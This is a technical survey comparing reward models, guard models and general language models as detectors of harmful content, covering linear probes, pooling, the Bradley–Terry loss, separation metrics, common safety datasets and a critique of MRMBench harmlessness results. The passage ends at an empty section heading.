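# Reward models and safety-trained encoders as detectors of harmful content

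## What is being compared, and how separation is measured

Companies that run chatbots need software that recognises harmful text, both to block it and to train their models not to produce it. Two kinds of language model do much of this work. A reward model scores a response to a prompt. It learns to do this from human preferences between responses, and developers use its scores to guide a chatbot's training. A guard model labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, and it learns from examples already labelled this way. Developers usually make both by fine-tuning (training further) an existing language model, called the backbone.

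Every language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it processes text. Fine-tuning changes these hidden states, so those of a reward model or a guard model might separate harmful from benign text better than those of a general model, meaning one with no dedicated training for either job. But a general model's training text contains plenty of harmful material, so its hidden states may already separate the two well enough. The same question applies to smaller networks that researchers fine-tune on abuse or hate-speech labels. The term "safety-trained encoder" covers any network trained on harm labels whose internal vectors are then used as features, including guard models, which are large and generative.

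### One request, two responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B gives a full, well-organized answer. B ranks higher than A on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness.

A reward model takes the prompt and one response and returns a single number, say 1.2 for response A and −0.8 for response B (both figures are invented). Which response gets the higher number depends on what the annotators were judging. A reward model that learned from helpfulness judgments alone could easily score B higher.

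A guard model gives its verdict in words. Llama Guard, built at Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023), outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the categories of harm. The probability of that first word serves as a graded score. The newer Qwen3Guard (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. When it classifies a response, it also outputs whether the response is a refusal. It should label response A a safe refusal and response B unsafe. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models, gives a real example similar to A, in which a request to make a bomb is refused and Qwen3Guard outputs "Safe". That label applies to the response, not to the harmful request.

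A general model outputs neither a harm score nor a label, but it does compute hidden states for A and for B, and a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict harm from them. The researcher can also train the same kind of probe on the hidden states of the reward model and the guard model, which puts all the candidates on one scale.

### Hidden states, layers and pooling

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for each token. For a text of T tokens, layer l yields T hidden states, each with D entries, where D is typically in the thousands for models with a few billion parameters.

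A classifier needs one vector per text, so somebody has to choose a layer and a way of reducing T vectors to one. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. The reason lies in how chat models work: each token's hidden state can draw on the tokens before it and on none after it, so only the last one has the whole exchange behind it. Mean pooling averages over all tokens instead, as Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, do:

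x̄ₗ = (1/T) · (xₗ,₁ + xₗ,₂ + … + xₗ,ₜ)

(here the last subscript, t, stands for the final position T). The choice matters. If a harmful request runs to 40 tokens and the refusal to 10, four-fifths of the averaged vector comes from the request, even though the probe is supposed to judge the response.

The comparison also depends on which layer is probed. A reward model's last layer feeds directly into its score, while a general model's last layer feeds into a prediction of the next token. Comparing only the last layers could favour the reward model just because the general model represents harm more clearly in a middle layer. The fair procedure is to probe every layer of every model and pick each model's best layer on validation data (labelled examples kept out of both training and the final test).

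### How a probe works

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced it to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. The researcher freezes the network, so that nothing inside it changes, and computes the pooled vector h for each labelled text. The probe turns that vector into a probability of harm:

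p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of D weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding up the results. Training adjusts only w and b. With y = 1 for harmful texts and y = 0 for benign ones, it minimises the average of the cross-entropy loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is small when the probe gives high probability to the right label. Jiao and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero and leaves a shorter list of entries that carry the signal. For more than two classes, w becomes a table with one column of weights per class.

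The probe is a flat boundary through the space of hidden states that separates harmful texts from benign ones as well as it can. High accuracy on new texts means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can recover the label, but not that the model uses that information when it produces an output. The test texts must be new because a probe with several thousand weights and only a few hundred training examples can fit almost any labelling of those examples, including a random one.

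More flexible classifiers, such as small neural networks, can also serve as probes. They may find distinctions that a linear probe misses, but they can also construct distinctions that the hidden states do not represent in any simple way, so comparing results from the two kinds of probe is not very informative.

### The reward score and its loss

A standard reward model has almost the same form as a linear probe. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write it as

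r(x, y) = h·w

where x is the prompt, y the response, and h the last-layer hidden state at the token that ends the pair. The difference lies in the training. Developers usually train w and the whole network beneath it together, and they train on pairs of responses where a probe would get single labelled texts. If annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻ for the same prompt, the model's probability for that preference is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and the Bradley–Terry loss is

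−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

With the invented scores above and A as the preferred response, the difference is 2.0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13, and training would push strongly to reverse their order. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the loss, so the loss alone does not determine the score at which harm begins.

Some models add such a point. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) trains a cost model, which scores harmfulness, by adding a term of the form log σ(s·C) to the pairwise loss for each response. C is the cost and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, so training pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of harmless ones below. Because a cost model resembles a reward model but also learns from harm labels, it falls between a reward model and a guard model. Its results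 should not count as evidence about reward models trained only on preferences.

Llama Guard's score has the same form. In the usual architecture, a language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the last hidden state. The log-odds of "unsafe" over "safe" is the difference between two of these sums, which is itself a weighted sum. All three candidates therefore end in a weighted sum of a hidden state, but they differ in who chose the weights and in what the underlying network was trained to do.

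### Measures of separation

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 user messages, of which 70 are harmful. This is close to the rate in *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where 7.10% of 10,166 real prompts to a chatbot were toxic. Suppose the detector flags 100 messages, with the following result.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here (50 + 880)/1,000, or 93.0%. A detector that flags nothing would also score 93.0%, because 930 of the 1,000 are harmless. When harmful content is rare, accuracy can therefore fail to distinguish a working detector from one that flags nothing.

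Other measures distinguish the two detectors. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (50 of 100, or 50%), and recall is the share of harmful messages caught (50 of 70, or 71.4%). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 58.8% for the detector that raises 100 flags and, by convention, zero for the one that flags nothing. The false-positive rate is the share of benign messages flagged (50 of 930, or 5.4%). Even at this rate, half of the flags are wrong, because benign messages far outnumber harmful ones.

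Any of these figures can mislead when read alone. In a test by Ji and colleagues on PKU-SafeRLHF data, OpenAI's Moderation API, a general filter for online content, had a precision of 0.96 and a false-positive rate of 0.002, but its recall was 0.05, so it missed 95% of the harmful exchanges.

Papers also differ in which version of F1 they report. Some give F1 for the harmful class only, while others, including Jiao et al., give macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes. The detector in the table has an F1 of 58.8% for the harmful class and 96.2% for the benign class, so its macro F1 is 77.5%. A reader comparing figures across papers can mistake the difference between 58.8% and 77.5% for an improvement in detection.

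All the measures so far require a threshold, a score above which the detector flags the content, and the result depends on where that threshold is set. The Qwen Team reports results for Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On prompts from the first version of the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model gets an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode does better, with 82.8 against 68.9 in strict mode. The model and its hidden states are the same in both modes, so these differences come only from where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn.

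AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separation without requiring a chosen threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is the natural measure for a reward score (with its sign flipped, so that higher means more harmful) because the score comes with no threshold. AUROC also does not depend on how common harm is, so a high value can coexist with the poor precision in the table.

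### Harmful prompts, harmful responses and the safer of two

The term "harm detection" is used for at least three different tasks. Two of these are judging whether a prompt is harmful and judging whether a response is harmful. Inan and colleagues give an example of a safe prompt with a harmful response, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and is advised to steal one from a zoo. Response A to the would-be serial killer is a safe response to a harmful prompt.

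Datasets too often blur the line between harmful prompts and harmful responses. For *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), annotators labeled each dialogue as a whole. The prompt gets the dialogue's label, and so does the response if the dialogue was safe. If the dialogue was unsafe, three language models vote on the response's label, since the harmful content may have come from the user alone. Without this vote, the data would teach a classifier that a refusal is harmful whenever the request was.

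Refusal needs a label separate from harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. A correct answer and a misguided refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them. The opposite problem arises when nearly all the safe responses in a dataset are refusals, because a probe can then score well by detecting apologies.

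Choosing the safer of two responses to one prompt is the task closest to what a reward model learns, but success at it does not guarantee success at the other two. For example, a reward model might score the harmless response 2 and the harmful one 1 on one prompt, and −1 and −2 on another. It picks the safer response both times. But when the four responses are pooled, the harmful response to the first prompt outscores the harmless response to the second, so the AUROC is only 0.75. The safer of two responses can also still be harmful.

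People also find ranking harder than labelling. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels but on only 60.91% of harmlessness rankings, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Labels are noisy too. Rao and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement, and got 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals. This noise affects a probe's measured performance, whatever the hidden states contain.

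### The datasets that recur

Seven datasets come up again and again in this literature.

- HH-RLHF, from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds comparisons between two responses: about 118,000 in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful one and 44,000 in which they chose the more harmful one. It has no absolute harm labels.
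- BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels on question-answer pairs, each judged as a whole across 14 harm categories, plus separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labels cover only 99,734 distinct pairs, so a careless split can put the same pair in both training and test data.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, its successor, has 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 categories and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons.
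- WildGuardMix has 92,000 examples with separate labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, including adversarial prompts written to slip past a model's safeguards. GPT-4 supplied many of the training labels; human annotators labelled the test set.
- ToxicChat holds the real user prompts described above.
- Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and the rest are prompts with responses.
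- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe prompts built as contrasts. It is a good place to catch a classifier that reacts to words like "kill".

### The comparison that would settle it

A clean experiment compares three copies of one backbone, one fine-tuned as a reward model, one fine-tuned as a guard model, and one left unchanged. All three are frozen and given the same texts, with the same pooling. The same linear probe is trained on the same labels at every layer, and each model's best layer is chosen on validation data. The models are then compared on a transfer test, meaning a dataset, style or harm policy that the probe's training data did not include. Any difference in the results comes from the fine-tuning.

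The comparison would be more informative with a fourth copy of the model, trained for equally long on ordinary conversations with no harm signal, because fine-tuning changes a model's objective and also exposes it to more text. If the aim is to learn whether preferences or labels shape hidden states better, both fine-tuned copies should also be trained on the same responses. BeaverTails would allow this because it has rankings and labels for the same material.

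Published work tends to hold some of these things fixed and vary others. Jiao and colleagues match backbones by comparing a classifier on a general model's hidden states with a guard model built from that same general model. But their classifier trains on the training splits of the test benchmarks, and the guard model is evaluated on the label it outputs, without a probe. This compares two finished detectors but doesn't show how well a probe would do on the guard's hidden states. Wang and colleagues instead give every model in their benchmark the same kind of linear classifier on its last-layer state, with the same training data for each task, but their reward models differ in backbone and preference data.

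## What the training objectives predict

The losses used to train reward models and guard models suggest what a probe should find, but only some of these predictions favour the specialised models.

### Present in the hidden state, and easy to read

Fine-tuning can't add information about a text to its hidden state, because essentially all of it is already there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, the standard left-to-right language models behind chatbots give two different texts different last-token hidden states. The hidden state is a very smooth function of the network's weights, so the weight settings that give two particular texts the same state form a set of zero volume. Random starting weights miss that set, and ordinary training doesn't move the weights into it. The theorem assumes smooth components,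 and rounding the numbers (quantization) can break it, but the researchers found no two texts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models.

From the activations of either a general model or a guard model, a powerful enough classifier could recover any label that depends only on the text. A linear probe is less powerful because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so fine-tuning can change how well it predicts the label and how many labelled examples it needs.

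As a toy example, suppose one entry of the hidden state, a, is +1 for a dangerous request and −1 for an innocent one, and another, b, is +1 if the response complies and −1 if it refuses. A good assistant complies with innocent requests and refuses dangerous ones, so the right value of b depends on a, and no weighted sum of the two separates good behaviour from bad. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its last layer, so that layer must contain something like the product a·b for the model to rank both kinds of pair correctly. If the backbone lacks this feature, preference training has to add it.

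Harm is an easier label, though, because a weighted sum of a and b can identify it without their product. A response is harmful here when a and b are both +1, so that a + b exceeds 1. The product would widen the gap between harmful and harmless responses, which helps when labels are scarce, but a general model that already represents a and b could do well without it.

### How each loss moves the hidden states

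Take a classifier with weights w that learns from harm labels. Each training step pushes the last hidden state of a text by an amount proportional to

(y − p) · w

where y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) and p is the predicted probability of harm. Harmful texts go one way along w and benign texts go the other, whatever the prompt was. Guard models work in much the same way, with w as the difference between the weights for "unsafe" and those for "safe".

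The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the preferred response by (1 − P) · w and the other response by −(1 − P) · w, where P is the probability that the model gives to the annotators' choice. The two pushes cancel, so the pair's midpoint stays fixed, although real movements are messier because all texts share the same network. Reward training therefore only orders the responses to each prompt, while guard training gathers harmful responses from every prompt on one side. This suggests that a guard model is more likely to have an advantage on harm labels.

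### Neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports that as image classifiers kept training, the last-layer states of each class drew in towards the class average, while the class averages moved towards equal distances from the overall average and equal angles to one another. With two classes, this neural collapse leaves two points on opposite sides of the overall average, which any probe can separate. So when a guard model's hidden states separate its own training labels, that is what its loss produces. It is little evidence that the states would also separate harmful from harmless text under another definition of harm, or in another style of text.

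Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that neural collapse did not extend to new images. They measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between classes. This ratio usually fell close to zero on training images, but on test images it stayed well above zero for every dataset and network they tried.

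They also argue that complete collapse would make the features bad for reuse. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into "animals" and "objects", with five kinds in each. If the network maps every image to one of two points, no classifier built on those points can name the right kind more than 20% of the time. They tested a milder version by training networks on two broad classes, saving copies at several stages, and fine-tuning each copy on the finer classes. The more collapsed copies were less accurate after fine-tuning.

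Similarly, training a guard model to separate "safe" from "unsafe" content could erase the differences between kinds of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. Llama Guard should lose less of this information because it also has to name the category of harm. This doesn't contradict Nikolaou and colleagues, because collapse is complete only in the limit of endless training. Before that, the states still differ, but perhaps by too little for a probe to use.

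It's unclear how far results from image networks apply to guard models. Hui and colleagues note that a network trained for less than one pass through its data doesn't collapse, and a short fine-tuning run may stop well before collapse. In their small preliminary experiment, the last layer collapsed sooner and more than earlier layers. If guard training does discard distinctions, a middle layer is therefore more likely than the last to retain them.

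### The offset that preferences leave open

Reward models have a different problem. Adding the same number to both scores in a pair leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and that number can differ from one prompt to the next. So for any c(x) that depends only on the prompt, the reward

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

has exactly the same loss as r. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out, the ranking of responses within each prompt and the accuracy on every preference pair don't change either.

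Suppose one user asks how to build a bomb and another asks for a cake recipe. Annotators prefer a refusal over instructions for the bomb request, and a recipe over a refusal for the cake request. Here are invented scores from three reward models that differ only in the constant added to every score for the bomb request.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb request, refusal | 2 | −3 | 7 |
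| Bomb request, instructions (harmful) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Cake request, recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cake request, refusal | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every pair has a difference of 2, so all three models have the same loss and rank every pair correctly. But in model 1 the bomb instructions outscore the harmless refusal to help with a cake, so any threshold low enough to accept that refusal also accepts the instructions, and the AUROC is 0.67. In model 3 the instructions outscore both cake responses, and the AUROC drops to 0.33, which is worse than chance. Model 2 separates the harmful response perfectly at any threshold between −5 and −3, but its training didn't favour that outcome over the other two. A cost model's loss also fixes a zero point, so the scores for each prompt can't shift freely in this way.

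The offset is unlikely to be arbitrary, because a reward model starts as a language model and has to generalise to new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lay between prompts for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, this share was between 34% and 64% for the models and about zero for the human ratings. The models therefore seem to have a large offset that the human ratings lack. But three of the six models had learned from ratings of single responses, and a loss on ratings does penalise a wrong offset, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't be the whole explanation.

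On the older HelpSteer data, where the human ratings do vary between prompts, the offset was useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's average score from separate responses, subtracted it, and kept the top 30% of responses. Subtracting the offset reduced the helpfulness of the responses they kept for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Thresholds still transferred poorly to HelpSteer2. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. These results all concern helpfulness, so they show that offsets are large in real reward models but not how much they hurt harm detection.

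### Why a probe may escape the problem

A score is one number, so an offset mixed into it is hard to remove, but the hidden state has thousands of entries. Suppose one of them, d, is 1 when the request is dangerous and 0 otherwise. For model 1 in the table, a probe could compute 3d − r, which gives 1, 3, −1 and 1 from top to bottom, and a threshold of 2 picks out the bomb instructions. For model 3, 8d − r gives the same four values. The probe can find these weights because it is trained on labels that are comparable across prompts, which preference pairs never are.

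This works only if a weighted sum of the hidden state can predict the offset, and the loss doesn't guarantee that either. Some indirect evidence suggests that it can. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five chat models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each, and scored the answers with three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained a linear model to predict the average reward for a prompt from a vector that a separate, general-purpose network had computed from the prompt alone. For one of the reward models, these predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average reward between new prompts.

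The average reward includes real differences in how well the chat models answered, so it doesn't measure c(x) alone. But no linear model could have done this well if the offsets were arbitrary. The result also somewhat weakens the case for the specialised models, because the information came from a general network that was never trained on preference labels.

### Harmlessness mixed with everything else

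Preference annotators rarely judge harm alone. In HH-RLHF, about 73% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, and a reward model trained on all of them has to fit both kinds with one set of weights. If its score is roughly helpfulness minus harm, a useless but harmless answer can get the same score as a useful but harmful one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the standard weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry approach, along with a bias towards longer responses.

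A probe on the hidden state may still be able to tell the two answers apart. But preference training pushes the hidden state directly along w, which blends helpfulness and harmlessness. Where the two conflict, as when a would-be serial killer gets a well-organised answer, the pushes from different annotators partly cancel. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons should detect harm better than one trained on general preferences, and pooling results from both kinds of model would hide the difference.

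### Reward heads and token probabilities

So far the argument has assumed that a weighted sum of hidden states generalises to new wordings. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the best evidence for that. They compared two ways to get a reward out of the same language model. An explicit reward model has the usual linear head on the hidden state. An implicit one has no head, and its reward is

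β · ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a fixed constant. Backbone, data and loss were the same for both.

Their theory holds the hidden states fixed and trains only the last set of weights. After one training step on a preference pair, the explicit reward of some new response with hidden state h changes by

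η · g · h·(h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the step size, g is a positive number, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and the rejected response. The new response gains if its hidden state is more aligned with that of the preferred response, even if the two have no words in common. The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share, and training can lower it for a paraphrase of the preferred response. For one-token responses, they prove that implicit rewards stay at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training. Explicit rewards eventually rank correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training data ranks correctly.

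In the first test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, ranking disagreement above agreement almost every time. The second test used six backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with all weights trainable, and UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences. The figures are average accuracies in ranking pairs.

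| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues also ruled out the alternative explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Implicit models trained to recognise a certain kind of route through a graph did so with over 99% accuracy, even though they never produced a correct route.

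This supports reading harm from hidden states. The support is weaker for reward models, because in the theory their hidden states come unchanged from the backbone and the reward head amounts to a linear probe trained on pairs. In the last row of the table, explicit models lost their lead when the subject changed and not just the wording. The lead may therefore not carry over to a new harm policy, which is closer to a change of subject. None of the tests measured harm detection. The main conclusions also held for a third type of model, which answers whether a response is good and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Guard models produce their verdicts in a similar way, so their format alone should not put them at a disadvantage.

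### How much of the backbone survives

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that two reward models trained on the same preferences don't end up much alike, which implies that preference training doesn't change the backbone thoroughly. They gave ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, 54 variants of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, and the researchers compared the ranks of words from a psychological word list.

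Llama-based models ranked words about agency (such as "success") higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion (such as "love") lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and of the pretrained models they were built on.

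These ten models differed in training data as well as backbone, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same Bradley–Terry loss, settings and preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. Across runs of different sizes, the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that many didn't close the gap between reward models built on a third family, Qwen, and those built on either Llama or Gemma.

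One-word answers about values are very different from harmful responses, and Christian and colleagues think that preference training deals well with harmful content. They also trained with low-rank adapters, which restrict how much the weights can change and may therefore preserve more of the backbone. Still, the result shows why a fair comparison needs a shared backbone.

### What to look for in the experiments

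If specialised training makes harmful content easier for a probe to detect, a probe on the specialised model should outperform one on its backbone. The difference should be largest when the probe has only a few dozen labels and shrink as labels are added. It should also persist in a transfer test. Guard models should gain more over their backbones than reward models do, and reward models trained on harmlessness should gain more than those trained on general preferences.

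If the sceptical case is right, a probe on the backbone should perform as well as the specialised models when each is read at its best layer. Guard models would lead on their own labels but lose that lead under a new harm policy, with the largest drop at the last layer. Changing the backbone would affect performance more than changing the training objective.

In both cases, a reward model should be better at picking the safer of two responses to one prompt than at sorting a mixed pool with a single threshold. A probe on its hidden states should close some of that gap, but this wouldn't show that preference training helped, because a probe on the unchanged backbone might do just as well.

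## Probing studies: reward models against the models they were built from

The most direct published test of reward models against their backbones is MRMBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test which human preferences a reward model's hidden states represent. For its harmlessness task, they trained the same kind of probe on 29 models that they list as reward models and on six general models. Reward models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 score 4 to 12 points higher than the matching general model. A few reward models on other backbones fall far behind, but their probes appear to have failed to train.

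### How MRMBench works

The responses come from PKU-SafeRLHF, where each has a harm grade from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Wang and colleagues freeze a model, run a prompt and a response through it, and take the last layer's hidden state at the response's final token. They train a linear probe on these hidden states from 12,215 responses, using cross-entropy loss, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 other responses.

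The benchmark has an Easy version with two classes, harmful and harmless, and a Hard version that adds a class for minor harm (grade 1), such as slight personal discomfort. Five other tasks use the same method to probe HelpSteer responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The probe gets very little training. Wang and colleagues train it for one pass through the data in batches of 128, which gives 96 updates, and pick the best of three learning rates (the size of each update), the largest of which is 0.00005. Such rates are normal for fine-tuning a whole network but very small for training a single layer. A probe's score therefore depends on how quickly it can learn the harm label, as well as on whether the model encodes that label. By comparison, *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) trains a last-layer probe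 for ten passes on a smaller release of the same data, though only on general models.

### The harmlessness scores

Wang and colleagues group models by size, so readers have to match each reward model to a general model themselves. The table pairs seven reward models with general models, based on names and, for UltraRM, size. Scores are percentages on Easy, and the last two columns show the reward model's lead over the general model.

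| Reward model | General model | Reward model's score | General model's score | Lead on Easy | Lead on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.9 | 80.4 | +10.5 ± 3.0 | +11.7 |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.5 | 80.4 | +6.1 ± 3.2 | +6.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 77.1 | +6.1 ± 3.5 | +9.2 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.0 | 77.1 | +4.9 ± 3.5 | +6.9 |
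| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 67.3 | 68.6 | −1.3 ± 4.1 | +7.3 |
| UltraRM-13B | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 54.5 | 78.1 | −23.6 ± 4.0 | −25.1 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Gemma-2-2B | 54.5 | 68.7 | −14.2 ± 4.2 | −22.9 |

The margins are 95% sampling errors, computed here from the published accuracies as

1.96 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is 1,000. On Hard they run from 3.4 to 4.2 points. The formula treats the two accuracies as independent, but both probes classify the same responses and probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true margins are likely to be smaller. They don't cover luck in training the probe. Wang and colleagues reran the top eight reward models with three random seeds, and the rankings correlated at about 0.89, which leaves room for neighbouring models to swap places.

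All four Llama leads in the table exceed their margins on both versions. The full results include more leads like these. Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 89.0% on Easy, 8.6 points above Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback scores 80.2%, 11.6 points above Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

The general models also range from 68.6% for Mistral to 80.4% for Llama 3.1. This 11.8-point spread is about as large as the biggest of these leads, so comparing a reward model with the wrong backbone could easily create or hide a lead.

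The tables are a better guide than the text, which contains some slips. For example, according to the text, GRM overtakes FsfairX on the Hard version, but in the table GRM scores lower, at 79.1% against 81.4%. The tables conflict with each other for one model, Tulu-2-DPO-13B, which has no reward head. It scores 70.1% on Hard in the main table and 79.4% in the full one. Llama-2-13B-Chat's 73.1% falls between these two figures, so neither is usable as evidence.

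### Three models with the same score

The printed scores for the reward models UltraRM-13B, RM-Gemma-2B and hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b are identical on all six tasks, including 54.5% on Easy.

| Task | RM-Gemma-2B | hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b | UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 72.7 | 90.9 |
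| Complexity | 90.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 71.7 |

UltraRM's column contains almost the same six numbers as the other two, but with the helpfulness figure moved to the end, probably by a copying error. Probes that used information from the responses would be unlikely to have such similar accuracies across three models with 2, 3 and 13 billion parameters. The accuracies would match if each probe predicted the same class for every response, because its accuracy would then equal that class's share of the test set.

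The class counts in the appendix fit this explanation. The most common training class is harmless on Easy (6,488 harmless examples and 5,727 harmful) and harmful on Hard (5,727 harmful, 5,583 harmless and 950 minor). If 455 of the 1,000 test responses are harmful under both versions, a probe that always picks the most common training class scores 54.5% on Easy and 45.5% on Hard. RM-Gemma-2B has exactly these two scores. This is an inference from matching numbers, but it is hard to think of another explanation for both.

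UltraRM scores 48.0% on Hard, slightly better than a constant answer would. The third model's Hard score is unclear. The table gives 53.7% both for harmlessness and for the average of all six tasks, but the six printed scores average 45.8%.

The failure probably comes from how the probes were trained. The name hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b suggests that the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, which includes many comparisons about harm. Training on those comparisons is unlikely to have removed all information about harm from the hidden states. One possible cause is the scale of the hidden states. If their entries are small, each update changes the probe's output only slightly, and 96 updates may be too few for the probe to learn to predict anything but the most common class. Training the probes for longer, or rescaling the hidden states first, would test this. Without such a test, the deficits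 of 23.6 and 14.2 points are not evidence that preference training destroys information about harm.

The same counts conflict with the description of Easy's labels. If Easy merged minor harm with the more serious grades, as described, its harmful class would have 5,727 + 950 = 6,677 training examples, but it has 5,727. The harmless class grows instead, from 5,583 to 6,488, which is close to the 6,533 that adding the minor cases would give. Easy therefore probably counts minor harm as harmless, in which case GPM's 90.9% is its accuracy at separating moderate and severe harm from everything else.

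Constant answers also undermine the benchmark's headline result, a six-task average of 79.6% for GPM against 75.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the five tasks other than harmlessness, GPM averages 77.4% and the general model 74.2%, while a probe that always gave the same answer would average 78.4% if the inference about constant answers is right. Harmlessness is the task where most probes clearly learn something, since even the weakest general model beats the constant answer by 14 points.

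### The odd case of RM-Mistral

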